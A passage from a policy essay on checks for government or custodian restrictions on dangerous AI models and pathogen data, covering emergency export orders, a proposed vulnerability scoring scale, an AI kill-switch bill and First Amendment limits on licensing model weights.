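Neither GISAID nor GenBank was designed to keep dangerous data from an attacker. GISAID checks users' identities, but mainly to protect contributors' credit. A custodian of functional pathogen data would have to be stricter, and a scientist it turned away could not get the data from an open database instead. The right of appeal that Bloomfield and colleagues propose would therefore matter more than at GISAID, whose contributors could also submit their sequences to GenBank.

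### What checks exist

The main proposals for checking a custodian, or a government with power over one, are at very different stages in the United States.

| Check | Failure it could reduce | How far it exists |
|---|---|---|
| Public criteria for restricting a model | Bad decisions | The government has designed a voluntary review but not published it |
| Independent appeal | Bad decisions and unfair exclusion | Limited court review of export orders; private custodians set their own rules |
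| Outside testing | Bad decisions and hidden loyalties | Some developers let government and private testers examine their models |
| Written findings, notice to Congress and expiry dates | Bad or politically motivated decisions | Proposed for orders against AI models |
| Speech protections in any licence for weights | Censorship and unfair refusals | Proposed; it is unclear whether weights count as speech |

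The Atlantic Council recommends that the government publish which abilities would trigger a review and how serious a weakness must be to justify an emergency order. Officials would then have to send their written evidence to Congress within 48 hours, and an order would expire after 30 days unless they produced new evidence. The Fable 5 order lasted 18 days, so the 30-day limit would not have shortened it. The written evidence would have made more difference, because Anthropic could have responded to it publicly.

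The proposal would require evidence of "broad, ongoing harm" before an emergency order, which would be too late for a biological weapon. A better rule would also allow a temporary order on strong evidence of a very serious danger, followed within days by an independent review.

Under the same proposal, CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, would assess the model, and the Commerce Department's export office could restrict it only after a written finding from CAISI. This would stop one office from acting as both investigator and judge. But CAISI is short of money and has no confirmed director. Companies might also share less with it if their disclosures could lead to a ban.

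A common scale for judging weaknesses would also help, and Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a method of bypassing safeguards on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it in an attack, and how easy it is to find. Anthropic says Amazon's finding would have scored very low for added ability. The scale could make future arguments more precise, but outsiders should have a say in it because the companies drafting it would often be the ones under review.

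The voluntary review that Trump ordered in June is so far a poor check because outsiders cannot see how it works. In mid-October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the government had still not released its framework, more than two months after the deadline for designing it. It was unclear which models the review covered, or whether companies could still share those models with foreign governments. Tech Policy Press reports that the review apparently excludes open-weight models. If so, it leaves out the models that nobody can withdraw after release.

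According to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*, members of Congress Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act to make sure that someone can stop a dangerous model, and cited Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as models with insufficient safeguards. In June, however, Anthropic was able to switch off both models within hours, but there was no fair way to decide whether it should.

### Free speech and licences for weights

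A law requiring developers to get a licence before publishing weights would raise a further problem, because the US Constitution strongly protects publication. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights are speech, but that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections.

Legal scholars disagree on whether model weights are speech. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other, while weights are mainly instructions for a machine. Another essay in Lawfare argues that language models are built from expression and have a good claim to count as "pure speech". If courts agreed, they would apply their strictest test, which requires the government to show a compelling reason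 for a restriction and make it no broader than necessary.

Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* predicts that many safety rules would survive First Amendment challenges, because courts would probably use a more lenient test. By contrast, Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks recent rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

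American courts have dealt with licences to publish before. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a state board that approved films, the Supreme Court required censors to act quickly, allow prompt review by a court, and prove that a ban was justified. In 1999 a federal appeals panel used similar reasoning to reject the export licensing rules for encryption source code, in a case brought by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein. The full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules, so the case left open whether such licensing was constitutional.

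For AI weights, equivalent protections would mean clear standards, a short deadline, quick access to a judge, and a duty on the government to justify refusing a licence. A developer would have to wait for a decision, but only until the deadline. If officials could not reveal their evidence safely, a judge could examine it in private, as one did in 1979 before temporarily blocking *The Progressive*'s article on the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped that case after similar information appeared elsewhere. A case over a model could end the same way if a foreign developer published a comparable one while the court was deciding.

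The First Amendment restrains only the government, so it would not help a scientist whom GISAID had suspended or whom an AI company had refused to vet. Legislators would have to give that scientist a right of appeal, or public funders could make one a condition of funding the custodian.
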